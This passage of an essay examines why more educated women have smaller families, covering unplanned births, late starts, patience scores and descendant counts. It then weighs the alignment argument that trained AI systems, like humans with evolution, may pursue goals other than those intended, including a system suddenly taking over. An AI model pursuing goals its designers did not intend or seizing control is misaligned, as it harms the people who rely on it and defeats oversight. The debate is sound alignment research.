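The pattern is similar in Spain. *Socioeconomic and demographic differentials in unintended pregnancies, abortion, and contraceptive use* (Seiz, Bueno and Borisova, 2026) uses a 2018 survey of 14,556 women. Of the university graduates, 13% had ever had an unplanned pregnancy, compared with 30% of women with only primary schooling. Among sexually active women who did not want to conceive, 72% of graduates were using contraception, compared with 46% of the least educated. Part of this gap arose because the least educated women were older. With age and other differences held constant, the figures were 70% and 57%.

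Unplanned first births in Spain were concentrated among young mothers. Once Seiz and colleagues held age at the birth constant, education no longer predicted whether a first birth had been planned. But some women become mothers at 19 because of an unplanned pregnancy, so comparing women who gave birth at the same age hides some of the difference between education levels.

Early births can account for the whole gap in family size between more and less educated women. *Effect of family background on the educational gradient in lifetime fertility* examines Finnish women born between 1940 and 1950. After the researchers left out women who had their first child before 20 (about 15% of mothers), graduates had 2% fewer children than women with basic schooling, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Icelandic records gave a similar result for births before 22. But leaving out the young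 Finnish mothers also removes their later children, whom they may well have planned.

### Whether unplanned births show a lack of foresight

Musick and colleagues discuss three possible causes of unplanned births: access to contraception and abortion, unstable relationships and incomes, and difficulty acting consistently on one's own plans. Only the last is clearly a matter of foresight or self-control.

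The evidence on access is mixed. In one survey, about a quarter of poor American women who did not want to become pregnant used no contraception, but only about 9% of those women gave a reason connected with cost or availability. Cost mattered more for abortion. North Carolina used to pay for poor women's abortions each year until the fund ran out. When the money stopped, abortions fell and births rose, although the women's wishes and foresight presumably had not changed.

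Unstable circumstances can also make it hard to say whether a birth was planned. Some poor women wanted to wait for a reliable husband and a house but saw little chance of getting either. Interviewers found that they sometimes stopped using contraception and left pregnancy to chance. A survey may record the resulting birth as unintended even though the mother half wanted it.

Some direct evidence points to poor self-control. After interviews with unmarried parents, researchers concluded that in about a quarter of the pregnancies, the couple had not wanted a child at all but were not using contraception. Musick and colleagues, however, found that differences in how much control women felt they had over their lives did not explain the education gap. Feeling in control is different from remembering to take a pill, so this test does not rule out self-control as a cause.

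*Best of Intentions*, an analysis of mothers in the NLSY79, offers another explanation, that girls who expect to go to college have more reason to care exactly when a child arrives. Once the analysis allowed for early disadvantages, less educated mothers were no more likely than others to describe a birth as unintended. On this account, disadvantage affects both how long girls stay in school and how much the timing of a birth matters to them.

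In Japan the education gap is reversed. *Gender Equity, Opportunity Costs of Parenthood, and Educational Differences* (Raymo, Musick and Iwasawa, 2014) used a survey of 2,373 married women and found that university graduates were more likely than less educated women to have had an unintended first birth. This would be hard to explain if education, or the ability that leads to it, always made people better at planning births. Japanese graduates may report more unintended births because motherhood disrupts their careers so much that a baby often seems to have come too soon.

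### Starting too late

A woman who prevents a birth at 20 has postponed a child, and her family ends up smaller only if she doesn't make up for that birth later. In the NLSY79, white college graduates had wanted 2.61 children on average but had 1.61, while white women who had not finished high school had wanted 2.40 and had 2.06. Musick and colleagues suspect that graduates fell short because they married and started families late, and because work and children were hard to combine.

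In the United States and all 19 European countries with comparable figures, women born in the early 1970s had fewer children on average than their generation had intended in its early twenties. Austrian women had intended 1.95 children and had 1.67. In Italy, Spain and Greece, the shortfall was more than 0.6 children.

In most of the countries with figures by education, the most educated women fell furthest short of the number of children they had intended to have. Highly educated women in Spain and Switzerland had about 0.9 fewer children than they had intended in their late twenties, compared with 0.3 fewer among the least educated. In Norway and Germany, every group fell short by less than 0.3. A late start therefore does not lead to the same shortfall everywhere, perhaps partly because support for working parents differs between countries.

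Averages can hide differences between the number of children individual women wanted and the number they had. If half the women in a group have one more child than they wanted and the other half have one fewer, the average number wanted will equal the average number born. The small shortfall among less educated women may therefore reflect many women having fewer children than they wanted, partly offset by unwanted births.

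Part of the difficulty for late starters is biological. A woman's chance of conceiving falls with age, especially from her late thirties. As an illustration, suppose that the chance is 15% a month for a younger woman and 5% for an older one. The probability of conceiving within a year is

1 − 0.85¹² = 86% for the younger woman and 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% for the older one.

After two years the figures are 98% and 71%. A woman who starts trying at 28 still has time if she doesn't conceive for a year or two, but one who starts at 38 and wants two children has to conceive, give birth, recover and conceive again while her chances keep falling.

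Testa gives reasons besides biology why postponing births leads to smaller families. Women may repeatedly put off a birth because of other commitments, or may lack a suitable partner when they are ready. Some also come to want fewer children. Testa cites research in which highly educated women lowered the number of children they intended to have more often than other women did, especially towards the end of their fertile years. A woman who wanted three children at 24 but is happy with one at 40 still counts as falling short, so the shortfall overstates how many children women still wanted but could not have.

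A woman who delays her first child to qualify as a doctor is planning carefully for her career, but she may overestimate how easily she will conceive at 39. Another may understand the risk and accept it. Both will have fewer children than they once wanted, and surveys of intended family size do not show which of them planned better.

### Patience

Patience might link education with small families, since long study and careful contraception both call for it. Psychologists study it through delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. They ask people to choose between, for example, $50 today and $80 in 30 days. A common formula for what the later reward is worth today is

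V = A ÷ (1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. For someone with a k of 0.01, the $80 is worth $62 today, so it is better to wait. For someone with a k of 0.05 it is worth only $32, so that person takes the $50.

Kong and colleagues had suggested that their genetic score for education partly reflected delayed gratification. Fieder and Huber (2026) tested a related idea on 5,693 of the Wisconsin graduates in *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting*. Nobody had measured the graduates' patience, so Fieder and Huber used a polygenic score for impatience. The score was based on a study of 23,217 customers of 23andMe, a genetic testing company, who had answered questions about money like the one above.

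People with higher scores for impatience had less schooling and became parents earlier. The score accounted for about 4.5% of the variation in years of education after high school, and for 1.9% of the variation in age at first birth among women and 1.1% among men. But it barely predicted family size. Women whose score was one unit higher, which is probably one standard deviation, had about 2% more children, and men had about 1% more. The result was marginal for women (p = 0.068) and not statistically significant for men (p = 0.28).

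Fieder and Huber report that the women's model explained 2% of the variation in number of children. The score itself accounts for only about 0.1%, given its weak link to number of children in the sample of 2,980 women, and the control variables probably account for the rest. Impatience might matter more in a full cohort, since the Wisconsin sample leaves out girls who became pregnant and dropped out of school.

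The links between the genetic scores look far stronger. The score for impatience shared 79% of its variation with the score for education and 57% with the score for age at first birth. As Fieder and Huber warn, these figures exaggerate how far the same genes affect impatience, schooling and age at first birth. Two scores can share errors if researchers estimated them from some of the same people. If impatient people with little schooling happened to carry a certain variant more often in that sample, the variant would get a misleading weight in both scores. Differences in ancestry can create similar errors.

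The way researchers built the scores adds to the problem. Where possible, Fieder and Huber used scores from a method that improves the estimates for one trait with data on related traits. If the impatience score was built partly from data on education, it will resemble the education score. The impatience score predicted schooling almost as well as the education score, which accounted for about 5% of the variation. The link between impatience and schooling may therefore be largely due to education variants included in the impatience score.

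### How much of the gap each route can carry

The table below uses NLSY79 figures to break down the gap in family size between women who did not finish high school and college graduates. A positive number means that a component makes the less educated women's families larger relative to the graduates' families. "Wanted births" include both intended and mistimed births, since in both cases the mother wanted a child at some point.

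| Source of the gap | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Number of children wanted in 1979 | −0.21 | −0.66 |
| Wanted births relative to that number | +0.58 | +1.75 |
| Unwanted births | +0.09 | +0.70 |
| Whole gap (rounded) | +0.45 | +1.79 |

Graduates in this cohort had wanted more children than other women, so differences in the number wanted explain none of the gap, and the other two sources had to outweigh them. In Britain, the wish to remain childless may explain part of the gap among women, but probably well under half, because the upper limit of one half assumes that no woman changed her mind after 23.

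How much of the gap unplanned births explain depends on whether women who had mistimed births would otherwise have had those children later. If all of them would have, unplanned births explain only 0.09 of the 0.45 gap among white women and 0.70 of the 1.79 gap among Black women. If no mistimed birth would have been replaced by a later one, unplanned births explain 0.42 and 1.37 of those gaps, respectively.

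The true figures must lie somewhere in between, because some women who avoid a birth at 20 have a child at 30 and others never have one. Those who never do first use contraception successfully and then postpone too long, so the gap cannot be divided between these two causes without knowing what the women would have done after avoiding the earlier birth. Patience may contribute to both, but the Wisconsin data give little sign that it greatly affects the final number of children.

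## What smaller families show about intelligence and evolved goals

Able people may have smaller families because they want fewer children, have fewer unplanned ones or start too late. Whatever the reason, their evolutionary fitness is lower only if they also end up with fewer grandchildren and later descendants. Parents with two children can give each one more attention, schooling and money than parents with four. If this helped the two children have large families themselves, their parents could still end up with many descendants.

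Evolutionary writers call this trading number for quality, where "quality" means a child's chances of surviving, finding a partner and having children. The gain in quality must be large to make up for having fewer children. If each child in a family of four has one child, the parents have four grandchildren. Parents of two match them only if each of their children has two children.

### From children to descendants

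Where many children die young, such an advantage is plausible. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, found evidence of a trade-off between the number and quality of offspring in Finnish parish registers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In rich countries today nearly every child survives, so extra care can do little to improve survival, but it can still improve a child's position in society. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, modern siblings compete more for what their parents can give because children no longer work to support the household, fewer relatives are around to help, and skilled jobs require a long and expensive education.

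The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan built a well-known theory on this kind of competition, but writers disagree about what it implies. Kanazawa describes it as the claim that parents maximise their reproductive success by balancing the number of children against their quality. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, instead read Kaplan as saying that people evolved to strive for wealth and status and to weigh children against them, because until recently wealth and status led to more surviving descendants. On this reading, few people are now too poor to have children and nearly all children survive, so the same striving produces small families with no reproductive benefit. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* also lists Kaplan's theory among those in which low fertility is not adaptive. Other theorists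 have proposed that low fertility is adaptive because a family's wealth eventually brings enough descendants to make up for having fewer children.

Goodman and colleagues tested the two versions on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They counted how many children these people's parents had and used registers to trace the descendants up to 2009. People from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than people from families of seven or more, and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher. The social benefit was largest where the parents were well off. It reached the great-grandchildren but shrank quickly. The parents' family size accounted for 2.0% of the variation in education among their children, 1.1% among their grandchildren and 0.3% among their great-grandchildren.

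None of this led to more descendants. Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's long-term fitness from the descendants living in 2009. They multiplied the number of children each descendant was still expected to have by the average share of the original person's genes that the descendant carried (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild). People from families of seven or more scored 0.12 standard deviations higher on this measure than people from families of one or two, and their parents also had several times as many children.

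In the Uppsala cohort, the number of children people had correlated with their estimated fitness at 0.84. Some correlation is unavoidable, since childless people have no grandchildren, so the shape of the relationship is more informative. It was linear over the whole range, in both richer and poorer families. If children from large families had reproduced less, the line would have flattened or bent downwards at the high end.

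High status did not bring a lasting reproductive advantage either. The children of high-status parents, especially the sons, had more children than others, but the grandchildren did not. The great-grandchildren had fewer children by 2009, mainly because each generation of these families had started later. Waiting brought these Swedish families no reproductive gain, though it can help animals in nature. The National Academies' *Offspring* (2003) explains that young animals do better to grow first, because a larger body lets them gather more energy and reproduce more later.

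Studies of other families mostly agree. In *Low fertility in contemporary humans and the mate value of their children* (2010), Kaptijn, Thomese and colleagues examined Dutch families. According to Kanazawa's summary, children from small families had more of the status that attracts partners, but people with more of it had fewer children. Parents with small families therefore ended up with fewer grandchildren.

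In Britain, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found a correlation of +0.1 between people's relative reproductive success and their parents'. People from large families had slightly larger families than average, whereas a trade-off would have led them to have smaller ones. Among Icelanders born between 1700 and 1920, the correlation between parents' and children's family sizes was zero, according to *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland*. Large families still leave more descendants when this correlation is zero, and the number of children people had correlated with their number of grandchildren at 0.63.

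Even without a trade-off in the whole population, genetic variants that lead to large families might leave the children less able to have families of their own. Zietsch and colleagues (2014) tested this in 16,268 Swedish twins. They compared identical twins with fraternal twins, who share only about half their genes, to estimate how far the same genes affect both the number of children and the number of grandchildren. The genetic correlation between the two was not distinguishable from 1. A correlation of 1 means that both have the same genetic basis, so selection cannot favour one without the other (Bolund, 2017).

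These twins were born in the same country and years as the Uppsala cohort, so the two Swedish studies partly repeat each other. Nobody has followed a modern population long enough to know whether wealth would protect a family's descendants in a future famine or war. But over the three or four generations researchers can trace, people who have fewer children leave fewer descendants. So higher cognitive ability goes with lower reproductive success among American women and higher reproductive success among Nordic men.

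### The argument about trained systems

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have used human reproduction as a warning. Developers train a system by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some measure. Natural selection shaped people in a roughly similar way, by favouring traits that led to more descendants. Yet people who know how to have more children often choose not to. A system trained towards a goal might likewise pursue something else once its circumstances change.

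In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argues that humans do not maximise inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of a person's genes that reach later generations through their own children and through relatives they have helped. Soares asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that would be better than that enjoyment at guiding them to safe places with plenty of food. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse and expects that others would too. He also doubts that parents would stop loving their children if the children could somehow live on without genomes.

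Soares calls this a weak claim and hopes it is uncontroversial. His stronger claim is that if an AI system cared about what is good only in the way that people care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Loving one's children and spreading one's genes usually go together. But something that pursues a goal with great power tends to end up in extreme situations, where things that usually go together often no longer do.

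People's behaviour readily supports the weak claim. In a comment on Soares's post, Ben Pace pointed out that a woman set on maximising her fitness could have her eggs removed and pay other women to bear thousands of her children. Hardly anyone tries anything like this. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that the public would turn on a woman who did. She also said she knew people who made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their children in mind, and who therefore waited for a better partner or more money.

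Rob Bensinger asked whether richer children actually have more children. If they don't, a parent who cared only about fitness should be strongly tempted to raise many poor children with few options, and it would be odd for that parent to find the idea repulsive. In the Uppsala study, small families raised their descendants' status but did not increase their number, which supports Bensinger. Parents who have two children so that both can go to university are pursuing something other than fitness, even if they describe it as doing the best for their descendants. Tekofsky suggested that wealth might still lead to more descendants over centuries, as it may have for a few Dutch families who have been rich for 400 years. She developed her view in a longer reply, *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, but later withdrew it after deciding that she and Soares had meant different things by "optimiser".

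### What selection selects

Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) objects to the premise that evolution optimised people for fitness. Selection favours particular traits, and which ones it favours depends on the surroundings. Peppered moths in England were mostly light until factories blackened some cities, where dark moths became more common because birds had more trouble seeing them. When the air cleared, light moths became the majority again. Biologists can calculate the fitness of each colour at any time, but that only measures how strongly selection is favouring it.

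Sotala illustrates this with a breeder who likes light moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the light version. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each moth that breeds contributes 100 sex cells, each copy of the light version leaves 45 copies on average and each copy of the dark version leaves 32.5. The light version then makes up 67.5% of the copies. It has the higher fitness, but it would be strange to say that the breeder was trying to produce fit moths rather than light ones.

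On this view, people have kept the goals that selection gave them. They still want to have sex, have children and look after them, and they have always wanted other things too. Sotala points out that limiting families is much older than modern contraception. In one study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. People today may be weighing children against other desires in the same way, but getting a different result because their circumstances differ. If so, a system trained towards a single constant goal might keep to it better than people appear to have kept to fitness.

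One reader objected that the traits are not arbitrary. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because more of them survived and reproduced, so survival and reproduction are closer to what selection optimises than any colour is. The reader also thought that the warning about AI still held after Sotala's correction. People still have desires that reliably led their ancestors to have children, but those desires now lead to fewer children, and a trained system's goals could likewise come to have different effects.

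Sotala answered by separating two versions of the argument. He accepts the weak version, that a goal keeps operating whatever its original purpose was, so a system that behaved as intended in training may not do so elsewhere. The strong version holds that human behaviour has become completely disconnected from reproduction, and that trained systems should therefore be expected to go just as badly wrong. He rejects it because most people still have children or want them. The reader replied that only the weak version mattered.

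The evidence on family size fits the weak version well. Educated people still want children, but that desire leads to fewer children when contraception is reliable, education is long and childcare is expensive. If the strong version were true, we would expect few people to have or want children.

### Humanity's numbers

Jacob Cannell defends evolution's record more boldly in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), arguing that humans are an enormous success by the standard of reproduction. He scores humans above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. The "sharp left turn" in the title is Soares's phrase for a sudden leap in a system's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. Cannell says that human intelligence was such a leap in ability, and the population grew. If intelligence regularly turned species away from reproducing, archaeologists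 might expect to find the ruins of other species that became intelligent and then died out.

Cannell's critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to the total. One of them described a gene that helps its carriers a little and harms the whole species. Suppose, for example, that women in a stable population average 2.1 children. A new variant then makes its carriers take food from everyone else, so carriers average 1.9 children and the rest 1.7. If half the population carries the variant, its share rises to 53% in one generation (1.9 ÷ 3.6), although it is shrinking the population and could lead to extinction.

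Relative reproductive success, which most studies of ability and fertility measure, also concerns an individual's share. The size of the human population, eight billion, therefore does not show whether able people leave more or fewer copies of their genes than others. Cannell considers this a quibble because he thinks humans are not a failure by any reasonable definition. He is right that intelligence has not made the species die out. But people could have multiplied because they enjoyed sex, loved their children and invented farming, without ever wanting to spread their genes.

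He also argues that if too many people lose interest in reproducing, selection will correct this, because those who want large families will pass on their genes and the desire will spread. Selection has some genetic variation to act on, since Zietsch and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for 24% of the variation in family size among the Swedish twins. But the correction depends on selection continuing for many generations, and Thomas Kwa noted in the discussion of Soares's post that a powerful AI system might face no further selection. In a later debate, *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, Cannell accepted that the comparison no longer holds if one system suddenly takes over. He likened this to a single medieval person gaining control of the world by magic, and put the chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by evolution's standard at only 50% to 90%.

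### Whether training resembles selection

How much this bears on AI depends on how similar training is to natural selection. Quintin Pope, commenting on Soares's post, thinks they differ in the most important respect. Selection could change the genes that build a brain and determine what it finds rewarding, but it couldn't directly change the values each person forms during life. As Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Thou Art Godshatter*, it's also true that no human being before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness. Pope compares evolution's chance of producing people who valued fitness to the chance of landing a plane at a particular airport by shaping its body before take-off. Training, by contrast, adjusts a system's thinking directly, and the system will probably have a concept of what people value.

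James Payor replied that training also takes no account of how a system gets its results. He argued that it strengthens whatever small changes improve the score, and has no separate store of values to adjust. If he is right, a system could understand what its designers want and still pursue something else that happened to earn the same score. Data on human family size can't settle this disagreement, which is about how trained systems work internally.

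People are adaptation executors, with desires for food, safety, friends, status, partners and children that used to serve fitness. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight therefore asks separately whether people still pursue these things and whether doing so still leads to many descendants. dynomight scores modern people out of ten on seven such desires, giving them 10 for status, 7 for parenting and an average of 8.2. dynomight admits that the numbers are made up, but few people would deny that the desires are still strong.

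The link between these desires and descendants has weakened far more. One Dutch sperm donor may have 1,000 biological children, more than any ordinary way of life could produce, yet few men show interest in doing the same. dynomight also offers the counterargument that sperm donation is an unusual case, and that people go to great lengths to have children, through fertility treatment and adoption. Some of that persistence comes from culture, because parents who value family life raise children who value it too. An AI system might have no comparable influence to keep it pursuing its intended goals.

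A commenter on dynomight's post is more hopeful, suspecting that people have evolved a resistance to substitutes for the things that matter most. In the commenter's example, people happily eat sweets without calories, but most would be horrified by a pill that gave them the joys of parenthood without a child. Some birds, by contrast, neglect their own eggs to sit on large fake ones. That resistance in people would fit the survey evidence that most still want children, though it leaves open how many they want and what they will give up for them.

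### From intelligence to divergence

dynomight also makes a further claim that bears directly on ability and family size: that people drifted from reproduction largely because they are intelligent. They can think and plan, and so find ways to satisfy their desires without the results that selection favoured. This could suggest that the more intelligent a person or a system is, the further it will depart from the goal that shaped it. The smaller families of high scorers might seem to confirm this.

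No published work appears to make a full argument from the fertility of able people to the behaviour of intelligent machines. Among academics, Kanazawa comes closest. He calls reproduction the ultimate, though largely unconscious, goal of all living things, and holds that intelligence draws people to new values that conflict with it, but he applies this only to people. Among writers on AI, the closest is an exchange of comments under Cannell's post. One reader wrote that low IQ and low education probably cause high fertility in women, and thought this fitted selection perfectly, because the genes of people with more children spread. Another agreed about the facts but replied that the people with the most power to choose their family size were choosing small families, and so abandoning evolution's goals as soon as they could.

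High and low scorers in the same society differ in schooling, jobs, parents and partners as well as intelligence, so the second reader can't attribute a difference between them to intelligence alone. Comparing them also doesn't show what would happen if one person, or a machine, became more intelligent and nothing else changed. Comparing brothers removes some of these differences, and in Sweden it made the link between ability and family size more positive.

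Human history is a better argument than test scores for the view that intelligence causes divergence from evolved goals. Only humans have invented reliable contraception, and they needed intelligence to do it. This argument doesn't depend on high scorers having fewer children than low scorers. People can take the pill without being able to invent it, so human intelligence could have separated sex from reproduction for everyone, in which case high and low scorers might have equally small families. The gradient could also be steep in a society where intelligence had nothing to do with the general decline in family size. The historical argument is limited because it rests on a single species, whose wealth, cities, schools and death rates changed at about the same time as its contraception.

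Able men in Sweden and Norway have more children than other men, which is evidence against the idea that intelligence in general turns people away from reproducing. These men may want fewer children but find partners more easily. That may have happened in the British cohort, where able men more often wanted no children but were no more likely to end up childless. However, if this explanation is right, family size can't be used as evidence about goals, and any argument about goals has to rely on what people say they want. Those answers don't show a general pattern either, since women in the NLSY79 who later graduated from college had not wanted smaller families than other women.

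Even where the gradient is negative, it is far too shallow to account for the fall in family size. Among the Americans whom Conley and colleagues studied, the average fell by 1.9 children between those born in 1919 and those born in 1955. At 0.14 fewer children for each 15 IQ points, intelligence alone could have produced this fall only if scores had risen by

1.9 ÷ 0.14 × 15 = 204 points.

At the usual rate of the Flynn effect, scores would have risen by about 11 points over those 36 years, and a rise of that size is associated with only 0.1 fewer children. Nearly all of the decline must therefore have come from something that affected people at every level of ability.

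A line fitted to human IQ scores gives no information about how large the effect would be far outside the human range. The slope is not constant even among people, as the Swedish men's results show. An effect that is hardly visible between an IQ of 85 and one of 115 could still become large in machines, which might one day differ from people in intelligence far more than people differ from each other.

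A change in behaviour also need not reflect a change in goals. In the economic model of fertility, a higher wage can lead people to have fewer children even though each child gives them as much satisfaction as before, just as someone may buy less fish when the price rises without liking fish any less. If able women have fewer children because their time is worth more to employers, their intelligence has raised the cost of having children, and cheaper childcare or a more helpful partner could lower it again.

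People who worry about AI could answer that the distinction is not very reassuring, because a system that stopped protecting its users when doing so meant giving up too much else would be dangerous whether or not its goals had changed. They would be partly right. A parent who cared only about descendants would mind losing income only if money led to more of them, so people's response to lost income shows that they care about other things too. That supports Soares's weak claim, but it gives no reason to think that more intelligent people care less about children.

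Finally, people cannot have drifted from the aim of spreading their genes if they never had it. Payor partly disagrees, because he thinks our ancestors did have some sense of the number of their descendants and the power of their families. Cannell points to the nobility's obsession with bloodlines. Pope answers that such ideas are related to fitness but not the same as it. A duke who wants an heir to his title may be content with one son, and may prefer one rich heir to ten poor ones.

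A defender of the analogy does not need to claim that goals drift. Perhaps selection never gave people the goal of spreading their genes, and they only behaved as if they had it while circumstances stayed the same. Similarly, a trained system might have goals from the start that happen to match its designers' wishes during training but stop matching them later. This is the weak version that Sotala accepted. Intelligence would then matter because it helps a system change its circumstances or find new ways to achieve its existing goals. Whether that happens depends on which goals training produces and what the system can do. Surveys of people who grew up with much the same desires and could buy the same contraceptives are little help in predicting those goals or abilities.
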